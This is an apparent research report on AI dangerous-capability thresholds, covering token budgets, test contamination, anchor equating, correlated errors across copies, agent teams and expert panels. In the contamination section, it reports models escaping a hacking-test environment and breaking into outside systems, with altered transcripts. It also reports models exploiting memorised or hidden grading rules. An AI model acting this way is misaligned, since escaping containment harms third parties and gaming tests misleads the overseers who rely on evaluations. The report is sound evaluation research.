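A two-part threshold would name both numbers, for example: the developer must add safeguards if the model scores at least 0.50 on this test, with this scaffold, for at most $100 per attempt. In symbols, the safeguards apply when

S(m / p) ≥ s

where m is the sum of money, p is the price per token and s is the cut score.

Stating the budget in money avoids an ambiguity about tokens. AISI's limits cover all the tokens a model reads and writes, but list prices differ for the two. Mythos 5.2, for example, costs five times as much per token written as per token read. A limit of one million tokens can therefore mean different amounts of work, depending on how many of them the model writes.

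The developer can measure S once, up to the largest budget it can pay for, and then convert tokens to dollars at the current price. Model B reaches 0.50 at about 32 million tokens, which cost $316 at $10 per million. The attacker with $100 can't afford that yet, but could if the price fell to about $3.16 per million. The developer can therefore watch the price instead of repeating the test whenever tokens get cheaper. It does need a new test when a better scaffold appears, because that changes the curve.

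The attacker might also switch to another model. If the cost of a given capability falls 5 to 10 times a year, something that costs $316 today will cost $100 in about six to nine months. A developer or regulator that reviews its thresholds once a year should therefore look at the score that $500 to $1,000 buys now, since $100 would buy the same score by the next review. This margin is rough because the price estimates come from general benchmarks and costs fall in steps.

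A policy might need separate pairs of numbers for a lone amateur and a well-funded group, because they have different budgets and could do different amounts of harm. Some regulations avoid this problem by using a model's training computation, which is fixed before anyone uses the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, warns that rapid growth in the computation used to run models could undermine such rules. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can have very different curves, as A and B do, but a rule based on training would treat them alike.

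## Test items that leak into training data

A score at a given budget is meaningful only if the model has to work out its answers. A model that has memorised them from its training data can score highly using almost none of that budget, whatever its ability. Exam boards have long dealt with candidates who have seen the questions, but some of their defences work less well for AI.

### How exam boards protect a test

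During the First World War, the developers of the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits, randomly distributed its items among several forms to prevent cheating and to make the forms about equally difficult (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*).

Boards still rotate forms, keep live items secret and limit each item's exposure, which is the share of examinees who see it. *The Impact of Cheating on IRT Equating* (Jurich, 2011) describes people who sat an exam on the American east coast to memorise its items, then passed them to clients who took the same exam on the west coast later that day.

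When an item leaks, the share of examinees who answer it correctly tends to jump. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) describes how a board can monitor its items for this jump. Replacing a leaked item costs money, but *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) argues that on high-stakes tests, overlooking a leaked item may do more harm than discarding a sound one.

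### How answers reach a model

A leaked exam item helps the candidates who see it. When a benchmark item and its answer appear online, any developer's software may collect them, and every model trained on that data may reproduce the answer. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a translation benchmark, notes that evaluators can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it. A model with tools can also search for the answer during the test.

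Contamination takes several forms, which need different remedies:

| Kind | How the answer reaches the model | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The training data contain the item and its answer | Keeping the items secret |
| Paraphrase | The training data contain the item in other words or another language | Keeping the items secret |
| Practice on similar tasks | The model has trained on many tasks with the same pattern | Changing the pattern as well as the items |
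| Search | The model finds the answer online or in the test's own files | Isolating the model and reading its transcripts |

Paraphrased test items are harder to detect than exact copies because filters that look for matching text miss them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model's score to GPT-4's level. It also lists two kinds of contamination that can occur even when the test items are kept secret. The training data may contain the published case report that an item was based on, or the outcome of an event that the model is supposed to predict.

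Whether knowledge from training data distorts a score depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a virology item asks for published facts, a model that learned them from the original papers has that knowledge and could pass it on to a user. If the item is meant to test whether the model can rescue a failing experiment, recalling the published solution gives a false impression of that ability. Practice on similar tasks can teach a real skill or just the habits that a particular test rewards.

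Looking up test answers online is hard to separate from legitimate web search. People who misuse a model can usually search the web, so banning web access could hide a real danger, but they won't find an answer key to their own project. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, Anthropic let Mythos Preview search the web but blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had found it on such a site.

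Isolating the test environment can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, the investigators disagree about whether the break-in gave the models an answer key, but the transcripts had been altered, so reading them would not have been enough. This was a single incident, and the safety settings had been deliberately relaxed.

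### Equating forms through anchor items

Rotating forms creates another problem for exam boards, because no two forms are exactly equally hard. If last year's candidates averaged 0.65 on the old form and this year's averaged 0.66 on the new one, the new form may be slightly easier, or this year's candidates may be better.

Boards can separate the two explanations by putting some of the same items, called anchor items, on both forms. The SAT, the American college admissions test, first used them for equating in 1941. If last year's candidates averaged 0.65 on the anchors and this year's averaged 0.70, this year's group is better and would have averaged about 0.70 on the old form. It averaged 0.66 on the new form, so the new form is 0.04 harder. A cut score of 0.70 on the old form becomes 0.66 on the new one.

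In symbols, the difference in difficulty is

d = O + (A₂ − A₁) − N

and the new cut score is the old one minus d. O is the old group's average on the old form, N is the new group's average on the new form, and A₁ and A₂ are the old and new groups' averages on the anchors. This simple version assumes that a point on the anchors is worth a point on the rest of the test. More refined methods also match the spread of scores or use IRT.

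### When a model remembers the anchors

Anchors have to appear on at least two forms, so they are more exposed than other items. Suppose an AI evaluator reuses anchors, and an older reference model scored 0.6 both on the old form and on the anchors. A new model is equally capable, with a true success rate of 0.6 on all the items, but it has memorised half of the anchors. Its score on the anchors is

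0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

and it scores 0.6 on the fresh items of the new form. The evaluator then calculates

d = 0.6 + (0.8 − 0.6) − 0.6 = 0.2

and concludes that the new form is 0.2 harder, although the forms are equally hard. The cut score drops from 0.70 to 0.50, and the model passes with 0.6. The leaked anchors don't even have to count towards its score.

The lower cut score also applies to every other model that takes the new form, so a clean model with a true success rate of 0.55 would now pass as well. Jurich found the same effect in simulated exams. Two 100-item forms shared 20 anchors, and 3,000 examinees took each form. In the cheating conditions, 10% or 50% of the new-form examinees had seen some or all of the anchors in advance. This raised the equated scores of the whole group, including the honest examinees, and none of the five statistical methods Jurich tried adequately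 corrected the error. The published version, *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating* (Jurich, DeMars and Goodman, 2012), recommends research on finding and removing compromised items.

The error reverses if the older reference model has memorised half of the anchors and the new model has not, for example because its developer filtered the training data better. Then A₁ is 0.8, A₂ is 0.6 and d is −0.2, so the cut score rises to 0.90. A later model with a true success rate of 0.85 would fall below the new cut score, although it is well above the original standard.

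Boards check whether anchors have become easier or harder over time. Li (2012) notes in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items* that boards often remove drifted anchors, but that the remaining ones may no longer represent the test.

Scales that link different benchmarks, such as the Epoch index, have a similar weakness. *The Price of Intelligence* uses a scale on which ten benchmarks connect older and newer models. Six of the nine that could be checked behaved differently for models from different years. Contamination would explain this, but so might other differences between the generations. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the two versions was 0.998), but it changed the distances between models. In one calculation, the estimated annual fall in the price of a given level of capability shrank from 59% to 32%. A cut score carried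 from one benchmark to another depends on those distances, so it can move even when the ranking stays the same.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public code repositories. For each one, a model reads a description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connected the benchmark to a capability threshold, because the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the "Medium" level of autonomy in the company's safety framework.

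OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems that distort scores in opposite directions.

Some of the tests were faulty and made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

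Contamination made models look more capable. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

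The faulty problems make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved 93.9% of the benchmark, leaving about 30 problems unsolved. The model must therefore have solved at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized what the tests required, or it may have guessed better than the reviewers thought possible.

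Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 on three versions of SWE-bench. It used another model to compare each solution with the original fix and removed problems where any model seemed to have copied the fix. At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each version, and Mythos Preview's lead shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. This is good evidence against widespread copying, but the check was mainly for copied code and comments, so it might miss a model that remembered only the name of a required function.

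OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

### How much models remember

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that as early as 2020, GPT-3's developers flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated. But overlap between a benchmark and the training data doesn't show what a model has memorized.

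*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested this more directly in November. The researchers gave four openly available base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some continued with other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and answer word for word, ignoring spacing and capitalization.

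| Model | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | OpenBookQA (science) | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% leaked | 80.1% leaked | 85.4% leaked | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

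ERNIE even reproduced a spelling mistake from one HumanEval problem. Marking the leaked items wrong moved it from first place to last.

That adjustment is too harsh for estimating ability, because a model might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so the model solved about 86% of those (17.2 / 19.9). It may be good at school mathematics or may have memorised more items than it recited. A developer who compared the adjusted 17.2% with a danger threshold could badly underestimate the model's ability.

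Evaluators can also write new versions of a test and see whether scores drop. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar comparison with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops could come from overtraining on the original tasks, but the changed tasks could also be harder. Evaluators could use equating to distinguish the two explanations, but only with models they know weren't trained on the original tasks.

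More specific evidence came from tasks with hidden grading rules. One task required a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges from the hidden test. When the model solved tasks normally, its output mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

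Faulty answer keys can also expose contamination, because a capable model shouldn't normally agree with a wrong answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to find items whose keys were probably wrong. One model that developers use to rate other models' answers agreed with the mistaken keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel couldn't tell whether the model had been trained on the items themselves or fitted too closely to the benchmark. They also found that such mistakes had carried over from earlier benchmarks into later ones.

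### Which way the error points

A leak lets unfit people pass a licensing exam, but on a test with a threshold for dangerous AI capability, it is more likely to cause a false alarm, which is the less serious mistake.

It also makes a low score more reassuring. If a model has memorised a share m of the items and solves the rest at a rate of t, its score is

s = m + (1 − m)t

For example, a model that has memorised 20% of the items and scores 0.60 solves only half of the others, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. An evaluator who doesn't know about the leak will overestimate the model's ability. If the model scores below the cut score, its ability is therefore even further below the cut than its score suggests.

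A leak can greatly change how much a test result shifts the odds of danger. In the earlier example of a rule-out test, a failure divided those odds by 16. Suppose a leak raises the pass rate from 95% to 99% for dangerous models and from 20% to 50% for harmless ones. A failure now divides the odds by 50, because harmless models fail 50% of the time and dangerous ones 1% of the time. A pass roughly doubles the odds, whereas before the leak it multiplied them by almost 5.

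This benefit is not guaranteed. If the leak instead lets half of the would-be failures in each group pass, then 2.5% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones still fail. A failure still divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 16, but a pass is now less informative.

Relying on the direction of the error causes problems. False alarms lead developers to restrict harmless models, and a test that nearly every model passes can't show that any of them is harmless. Frequent false alarms also give developers an excuse to dismiss a real alarm, because they can always suggest that a high score came from memorised answers.

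The argument also makes the risky assumption that nothing else in the test lowers scores. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.2 of the 45 SWE-bench Verified problems in Anthropic's earlier checkpoint, just under the required half. If three of the problems had faulty tests that the model could never pass, it solved just over half of the other 42.

Memorisation can lower a score when the test changes. Kimi K3.1 kept following a remembered grading rule after researchers edited the task to contradict it. A model like this might fail a modified test even though it can do the task. Contaminated anchors can also be dangerous, because they raise the cut score if the older reference models memorised them. A low score on a leaked test is therefore good evidence of inability only if the items work properly and the cut score doesn't depend on contaminated models.

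### Can evaluators prevent leaks?

Keeping items private is the most obvious remedy, and it works against exact copies and paraphrases as long as the items don't leak. But an outside evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service has to send the developer the items and trust that nobody will train on them. Privacy also makes faults harder to find, because outsiders can't check or reproduce the results. A private version of SWE-bench Verified could have contained just as many faulty problems.

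Items newer than the training data avoid this problem for a while. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training cutoff, and the model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. These scores can't come from memorised solutions to the six problems. But the next model may train on the published solutions, and a model with web access could find them during the test. Next year's problems may also be harder or easier, so a fixed cut score would need equating.

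Generated variants change the details of an item while keeping the skill it tests. Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts. It rewrote 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, which suggests that memorisation had little effect. However, if the rewritten items were easier, their lower difficulty could have hidden some memorisation.

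Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the kinds of changes to make to test items before the test and reporting scores on both the original and changed versions. This prevents evaluators from picking the variants that give a convenient result. But good variants aren't always possible. Anthropic dropped another image benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and few of its questions could be rewritten at similar difficulty.

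The most thorough remedy is to replace the whole test form and keep the performance standard. A panel reads the same written description of the dangerous capability and sets a cut score for the new items. This requires no anchor items, so old leaks can't affect it. But cut scores also depend on the judges and the method. If the new cut score differs from the old one, you can't tell from the scores alone whether the difficulty of the items or the strictness of the judges changed. Equating the two forms would help to distinguish these.

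### Who can equate secret forms?

Whoever equates two forms of a test needs to see both forms and have examinees who can take them. An exam board can do this, but in AI the developers have the models and outside groups often write the items. If a developer does the equating, it has to be given the secret items, even though it also trains the next model and has an interest in the result. An outside group would need access to enough models to do the equating itself.

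Exam boards use anchor items, which appear on both forms of a test, partly because people who take two full forms may get tired or learn from the first. AI models do neither, so an outside evaluator could keep copies of several older models and run both forms on all of them, without reusing any items. If these reference models average 0.61 on the old form and 0.56 on the new one, the new form is 0.05 harder, and a cut score of 0.70 becomes 0.65.

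The reference models must have finished training before any of the items could leak, and the evaluator should run them on its own computers without web access. Openly available models are the easiest to keep, because a company may withdraw a model it offers only through its own service. Some reference models also need to score near the cut score. If all of them fail nearly every item on both forms, the evaluator will learn little about how the forms differ in difficulty.

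Of the requirements for equating that Moses lists, the hardest to meet is that the result should not depend on which group takes the test. Different items may be hard for new models, just as different items were hard for chatbots and students on the chemistry test. A form that is 0.05 harder for models from 2025 could be easier for models from 2027. The evaluator can check this in part by calculating the difference in difficulty separately for older and newer reference models, or for models from different developers. If the results differ, no single conversion will be right for the next model.

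When exam boards can't use anchors, they can instead adjust for differences between groups using other information about the examinees, such as school grades or scores on other tests (*Sequential generalized kernel equating*, 2026). For AI models, the obvious substitute is scores on other benchmarks, but public benchmarks may have leaked too.

An independent institute with its own hardware could do the equating and publish the conversion without publishing the items. Outsiders would still have to trust its work, but a second institute could repeat the calculation with different reference models. Sharing the items with more institutes makes the result easier to check but a leak more likely.

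## One decision for every copy of a model

Secure items and careful equating make a correct decision about a model more likely, but they don't reduce the number of copies a wrong decision affects. A licensing board that passes a candidate by mistake admits one incompetent person, while a developer that wrongly places a model below a capability threshold makes that mistake about every running copy.

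### When errors stop averaging out

Suppose a licensing board misjudges 5% of its candidates, and its errors are independent. Out of 10,000 decisions, about 500 will be wrong, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. The board can therefore be fairly sure that between 450 and 550 decisions are wrong.

If a developer makes one decision with the same 5% chance of error and applies it to 10,000 copies, the expected number of wrong decisions is still 500, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. The standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 2,180.

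Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the survey statisticians' correction for clustering, which also covers the cases in between:

variance = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of decisions, p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between any two decisions. A correlation of 0 gives the board's standard deviation of 22, and a correlation of 1 gives the developer's 2,180. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 22 to 219.

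A real board's errors are correlated too, because all its candidates face the same cut score. If the panel sets it too low, too many people pass that year. But this error changes the result only for candidates who score near it, while a wrong decision about a model affects all its copies.

The larger spread matters because harm can grow more than proportionally with the number of errors. A health service might cope with 500 incompetent doctors, because their colleagues catch most of the mistakes, but could hardly cope with 10,000. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, the single decision causes about 20 times as much harm on average as the independent ones (5,000,000 against 250,475). To match the board's average harm, the developer would have to cut its error rate from 5% to 0.25%. The square is only an illustration, but whenever harm grows more than proportionally, a decision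 about every copy needs a lower error rate than a decision about one person.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study a related problem in hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own assessor or a more accurate ranking from a common vendor. If both use the vendor, the second firm takes the next name on the same list instead of getting an independent opinion, so a mistake in the ranking can hurt both. They prove that each firm may do best to choose the vendor even though both would be better off if neither did.

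Something similar can happen when several developers or regulators use the same dangerous-capability test, because a flaw in the test misleads all of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure shared failures with a ratio:

H = share of cases in which every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If failures are independent, H is 1. Suppose two tests each miss 5% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of dangerous models will pass both tests. If 3% pass both, H is 12 (3% divided by 0.25%), and adding the second test has reduced the share of dangerous models that go undetected only from 5% to 3%.

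In one set of experiments, systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Results were mixed for systems built on the same pre-trained model, and depended on how the researchers had adapted it. A model that a customer has fine-tuned may also fail in different ways from the version the developer tested, which makes it harder to treat the two as copies.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think that critics have exaggerated the dangers (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants will end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. These results don't carry over to capability thresholds, because models don't compete for a fixed number of passes, so any number of copies can fall on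 the same side of a cut score.

Two of Hedden and Raghavan's other points do apply. Bias may be easier to find in one shared algorithm than in many that interact, and a single decision can combine several assessments, which brings back some of the averaging. A developer could use tests from different organisations, with different items and methods, but this helps only if the tests don't tend to miss the same models.

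### A hundred tries at one task

Running many copies also gives a user many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.87. But a score of 2% can also come from a model that always solves the same 2% of tasks and never solves the others. A hundred tries then add nothing. Three invented models with the same score on a single try show the range:

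| Chance of success per try | Tasks solved with 1 try | With 10 tries | With 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every task | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 4% on half of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 100% on 2% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A developer who runs each task once can't tell these models apart.

Bay and Yearick prove that the formula gives an upper limit when p is the average success rate over a set of tasks, and that a real model stays below that limit if its chance of success differs between tasks. They also checked whether attempts at the same task are independent, using a small Llama model that had tried 500 mathematics problems in five separate sessions of 256 attempts each. Its success rate on a given problem barely changed from session to session (a correlation of 0.0007), so new attempts were almost independent. But its chance of success varied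 a great deal from problem to problem.

Real models fall between two extremes, one where extra attempts add nothing and one where every task has the same chance of success on each attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an openly available model fixed 15.9% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. If every bug had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have been enough to reach 58%. With a cut score of 50%, the model would have failed with one attempt and passed with 250.

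Later results show a clearer limit on how much repeated attempts help. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of 290 hard mathematics problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Going from 16 runs to 32 raised the second figure by only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none.

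GPT-5 may still have had a small chance of success despite these failures. After 132 failures in a row on one problem, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 2.2%. If the rate were 0.1%, 10,000 copies trying once each would almost certainly produce at least one success. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row on each task, and few evaluators could afford that many runs of a long task.

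A ceiling also applies only to the models tested. Epoch AI estimated that all the models it had run by October 2025 would together solve less than 70% of the problems, however often they tried. According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), two newer models each scored about 87% by June 2026, although Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12 by then.

Training that rewards answers an automatic checker accepts can raise a model's score for a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts (*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, 2026). A new model could then look more capable than its predecessor on one attempt but less capable on many, so a cut score needs to specify the number of attempts.

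Extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the successful one. The small Llama model found the right answer at least once for 88% of the 500 problems, but its most common answer was right for only 45%. Repeated attempts, like larger token budgets, may therefore matter more for hacking than for laboratory work, where feedback is slow. Unlike failed attempts in a test, failed attacks on a real target may alert its defenders.

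### When copies work as a team

Copies that share their results can sometimes do what separate attempts can't. If a project has three steps and a copy has a 10% chance of completing each one, a copy working alone has a 0.1³, or 0.001, chance of finishing. The chance that at least one of 100 separate copies finishes is about 10%. If 33 copies instead work on each step and pass on the first correct result, each step has a 0.97 chance of success, and the whole project has a 0.91 chance. The copies do a similar amount of work in both cases. The advantage of sharing depends on the copies being able to check each step, since otherwise they would pass on mistakes.

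The largest published example is from September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. They produced a computer-checked proof that the speed of a fluid in these equations can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the run worked:

1. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
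2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours.
3. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. The staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model needed 17 more hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

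The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. At $40 per million, the list price of Claude Mythos 5.2, those tokens would cost $5.2 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that company executives mentioned, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If 10,000 agents took part, each used roughly 13 million tokens on average, while Anthropic's sequence-design test gave a model one million.

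The run shows what a large group of agents can achieve with some human direction, but not how much the teamwork contributed. OpenAI reports no comparison run that used the same number of tokens with one agent, or with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

Controlled comparisons have used much smaller teams, with mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, keeping prompts, tools and computation equal. A team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The researchers think that teams lose information when agents summarise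 their work for one another, and that each agent has too few tokens left for its own part. They estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks.

Yang and Shi (2026) tested that rule on simulated customer-service conversations in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* Teams of three agents worked under a token limit based on what a single agent normally used. They did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons, and by about 28 percentage points on average in the main analysis. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, teams without the token limit at best matched the single agent, and they used 5.5 times as many tokens. The agent that made the plans couldn't see the descriptions of the tools, so a better-designed team might have done better.

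Other tasks suit teams more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that a team of ten copies scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, 3.1 points above the best single agent, even though that agent was already far above 45%. The team was also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with 10 million tokens, but it cost more. *WybeCoder* (2026) had GPT-5 write programs together with proofs that they were correct. Until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls, giving more computation to one cooperating team worked better than starting a second, separate team.

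None of these controlled studies used anywhere near 10,000 agents, but they show that a single agent's score can greatly overestimate or underestimate what a team will achieve, depending on the task. An attacker can choose whichever works better, so an evaluator who wants to measure the model's maximum performance should test both a single agent and a team.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". The company gave two reasons for placing Opus 5 below this threshold. AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The pace of progress reflects all the copies that staff use, including any that work together. The second reason is weaker evidence that the model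 is below the threshold, because a thousand copies might do much of a team's work even if no single copy could replace a senior member.

A threshold that sets both a score and a budget could cover teams of copies if the budget applied to the whole team. For a well-funded attacker, the budget might be $5 million in total, spent on any number of agents. Evaluators could rarely afford a test of that size, but they could run the same tasks with 1, 10 and 100 agents and check whether the score is still rising at 100. If it is, a low score for one agent is poor evidence that a thousand would fail.

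### Withdrawing a model

Having one decision for every copy can also make a mistake easier to correct. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, add safeguards to every copy at once, or withdraw it. By contrast, a licensing board that discovers it has been passing incompetent doctors has to find and act against each of them individually.

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from supplying them to any foreign national, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Although the cause was not a mistaken test result, the case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model completely. Every customer loses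 access at once, which gives a company a reason to delay a withdrawal.

Quick withdrawal can make up for the larger spread of errors. In the earlier example, the board's 500 incompetent doctors might each practise for 30 years, or 15,000 years in total. If the developer discovers its mistake after two weeks, its 10,000 copies have run for a total of about 385 years. But this comparison assumes that harm builds up gradually and that someone notices it. Withdrawing the model can't delete weapon instructions that a user has already saved, or undo an attack that succeeded in the first week.

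A developer can correct a wrong decision to host a model, but it can't fully reverse a decision to publish the weights, because it has no control over other people's copies. The same test result may therefore justify hosting a model but not publishing it, and a cautious developer would set a lower cut score for publication.

### Approving a type of aircraft

A decision about an AI model is closer to an aircraft type certificate than to a pilot's licence, which certifies one person. A type certificate approves a design, and every aircraft built to that design relies on the same approval.

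Aviation authorities take the number of flights into account when they decide how safe a design must be. For large airliners, American and European rules limit the probability of each catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause one. If aircraft of one type fly 10 million hours a year, a given condition at that limit would occur about once a century. Whoever sets a capability threshold could likewise start from the total number of attempts people will make with a model and work back to an acceptable risk per attempt. However, evaluators can't yet measure risks anywhere near as small as one in a billion.

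The certificate also sets operating limits, such as a maximum weight, and a manufacturer needs further approval for major changes to the design. For an AI model, the limits could cover its tools, its safeguards and how many copies one customer may run at once. Fine-tuning or a much better scaffold could count as a change that requires a new test.

Aviation authorities keep monitoring an aircraft type after they approve it. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and flight-control software common to the type played a part in both. Regulators around the world grounded every aircraft of the type, and the US regulator let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. A single approval had allowed the same fault into every aircraft, but regulators were also able to ground them all.

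Type approval fits hosted models much better than published weights, because nobody can withdraw copies that are on private computers. Even hosted models differ from aircraft in three ways. Aircraft engineers can test parts separately and calculate how they will fail together, which AI developers mostly can't do. Some users will try to get around a model's safeguards, whereas pilots try to keep an aircraft within its limits. Copies of a model may also be able to do things together that none could do alone, so they may need to be tested as a group, which airliners don't.

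## Expert panels, written definitions and revision

Decisions that cover every copy of a model increasingly depend on human judgement, because models have passed most of the tests that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous capabilities. Education has long experience of organising this kind of judgement. Its procedures for setting standards mostly don't need a population of examinees, although much of the statistics does.

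### A panel without examinees

A well-run panel follows roughly six steps, and a developer could take all of them for an AI model:

1. Someone writes the performance standard. The writer has to understand the danger, for example what stops a novice from making a weapon, but needs no data about test takers.
2. The organisers choose judges who know the work, then train them on sample cases until they read the standard in the same way.
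3. Each judge gives a rating alone.
4. The judges compare their ratings, explain their reasons and rate again in private.
5. The organisers keep a record of the instructions, the judges' backgrounds and the ratings from every round.
6. A separate body makes the decision and explains any departure from the panel's advice.

AI evaluators can't give judges the usual figures on examinees' results, but they can still show them how far they disagree with one another.

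The borderline examinee is harder to replace, but judges who rate finished work don't have to imagine one. In education's body-of-work method, judges read complete sets of students' answers and decide which performance level each set shows. A panel assessing AI could read full records of attempts at research projects, even if all came from a single model, and decide whether each attempt would be acceptable from an entry-level researcher.

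A careful procedure lets outsiders see who the judges were, what question they answered and how much they disagreed, but it doesn't make their verdict correct or settle whether such verdicts are arbitrary.

### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

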